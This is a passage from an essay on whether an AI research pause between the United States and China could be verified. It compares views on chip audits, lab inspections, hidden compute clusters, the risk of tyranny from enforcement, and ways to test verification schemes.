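More access might not settle such a dispute. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the treaty use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. AI could speed up this loop, because software that finds violations in a company's records can also find the company's secrets.

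### Three views of feasibility

AI Frontiers argues that inspection is already good enough and that governments lack only the political will. Whole-Lab Inspection would cover the known companies, and an audit of the main chip suppliers would show how many chips exist and how many are missing. AI Frontiers argues that this could support many years of delay, giving the two countries time to develop better tools.

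Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden chips are the part of the problem most likely to defeat inspectors. They expect governments to be able to control known chips and track new ones, even as the computation needed for a violation falls. If monitoring failed, inspectors could cut the power to a site, and governments could halt production, since TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Scher shares their worry about small hidden clusters.

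This optimism about known chips relies on cutting their power, which stops permitted work too. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that governments have so much control over the inputs to AI. It notes that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making the kind of chip they were meant to block. But those chips were for a Huawei phone, and making them doesn't show that SMIC could secretly supply a large data centre.

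Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, objects to enforcement itself because she thinks the global institutions needed for a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny. This objection becomes stronger as a ban goes on, because inspections would have to shift from data centres towards home computers as training became cheaper. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

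Supporters of a ban can reply that ordinary laws and social disapproval have held back other research, such as human cloning, without a world police force. Most researchers want a salary, colleagues and credit for their work, and a ban would take away all of these. This argument is persuasive for the first few years, but it is weaker if a handful of people with AI agents can replace the thousands who leave.

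The three camps are partly discussing different policies. AI Frontiers considers a slowdown lasting years, while Belrose worries about institutions that might never go away. A few facts would still narrow the disagreement. If important discoveries usually needed hundreds of chips, inspectors could ignore small clusters and Belrose's objection would be much weaker. If eight chips and some agents were enough, auditing known companies would miss much of the danger. Knowing how many existing chips governments could trace would also help, as would knowing whether progress falls in proportion to research effort or only with its square root.

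Governments could investigate some of this before signing anything. Daley suggests testing proposed verification systems against agreed threats, having the tests independently replicated, and publishing the ranges of uncertainty. To test verification of a research ban, a volunteer company could hide a few harmless projects among its real ones, and inspectors from both countries could see how many they found and how many innocent teams they accused. Companies could also give research teams of different sizes the same problem and the same number of chips, and measure how much less progress the smaller teams made.
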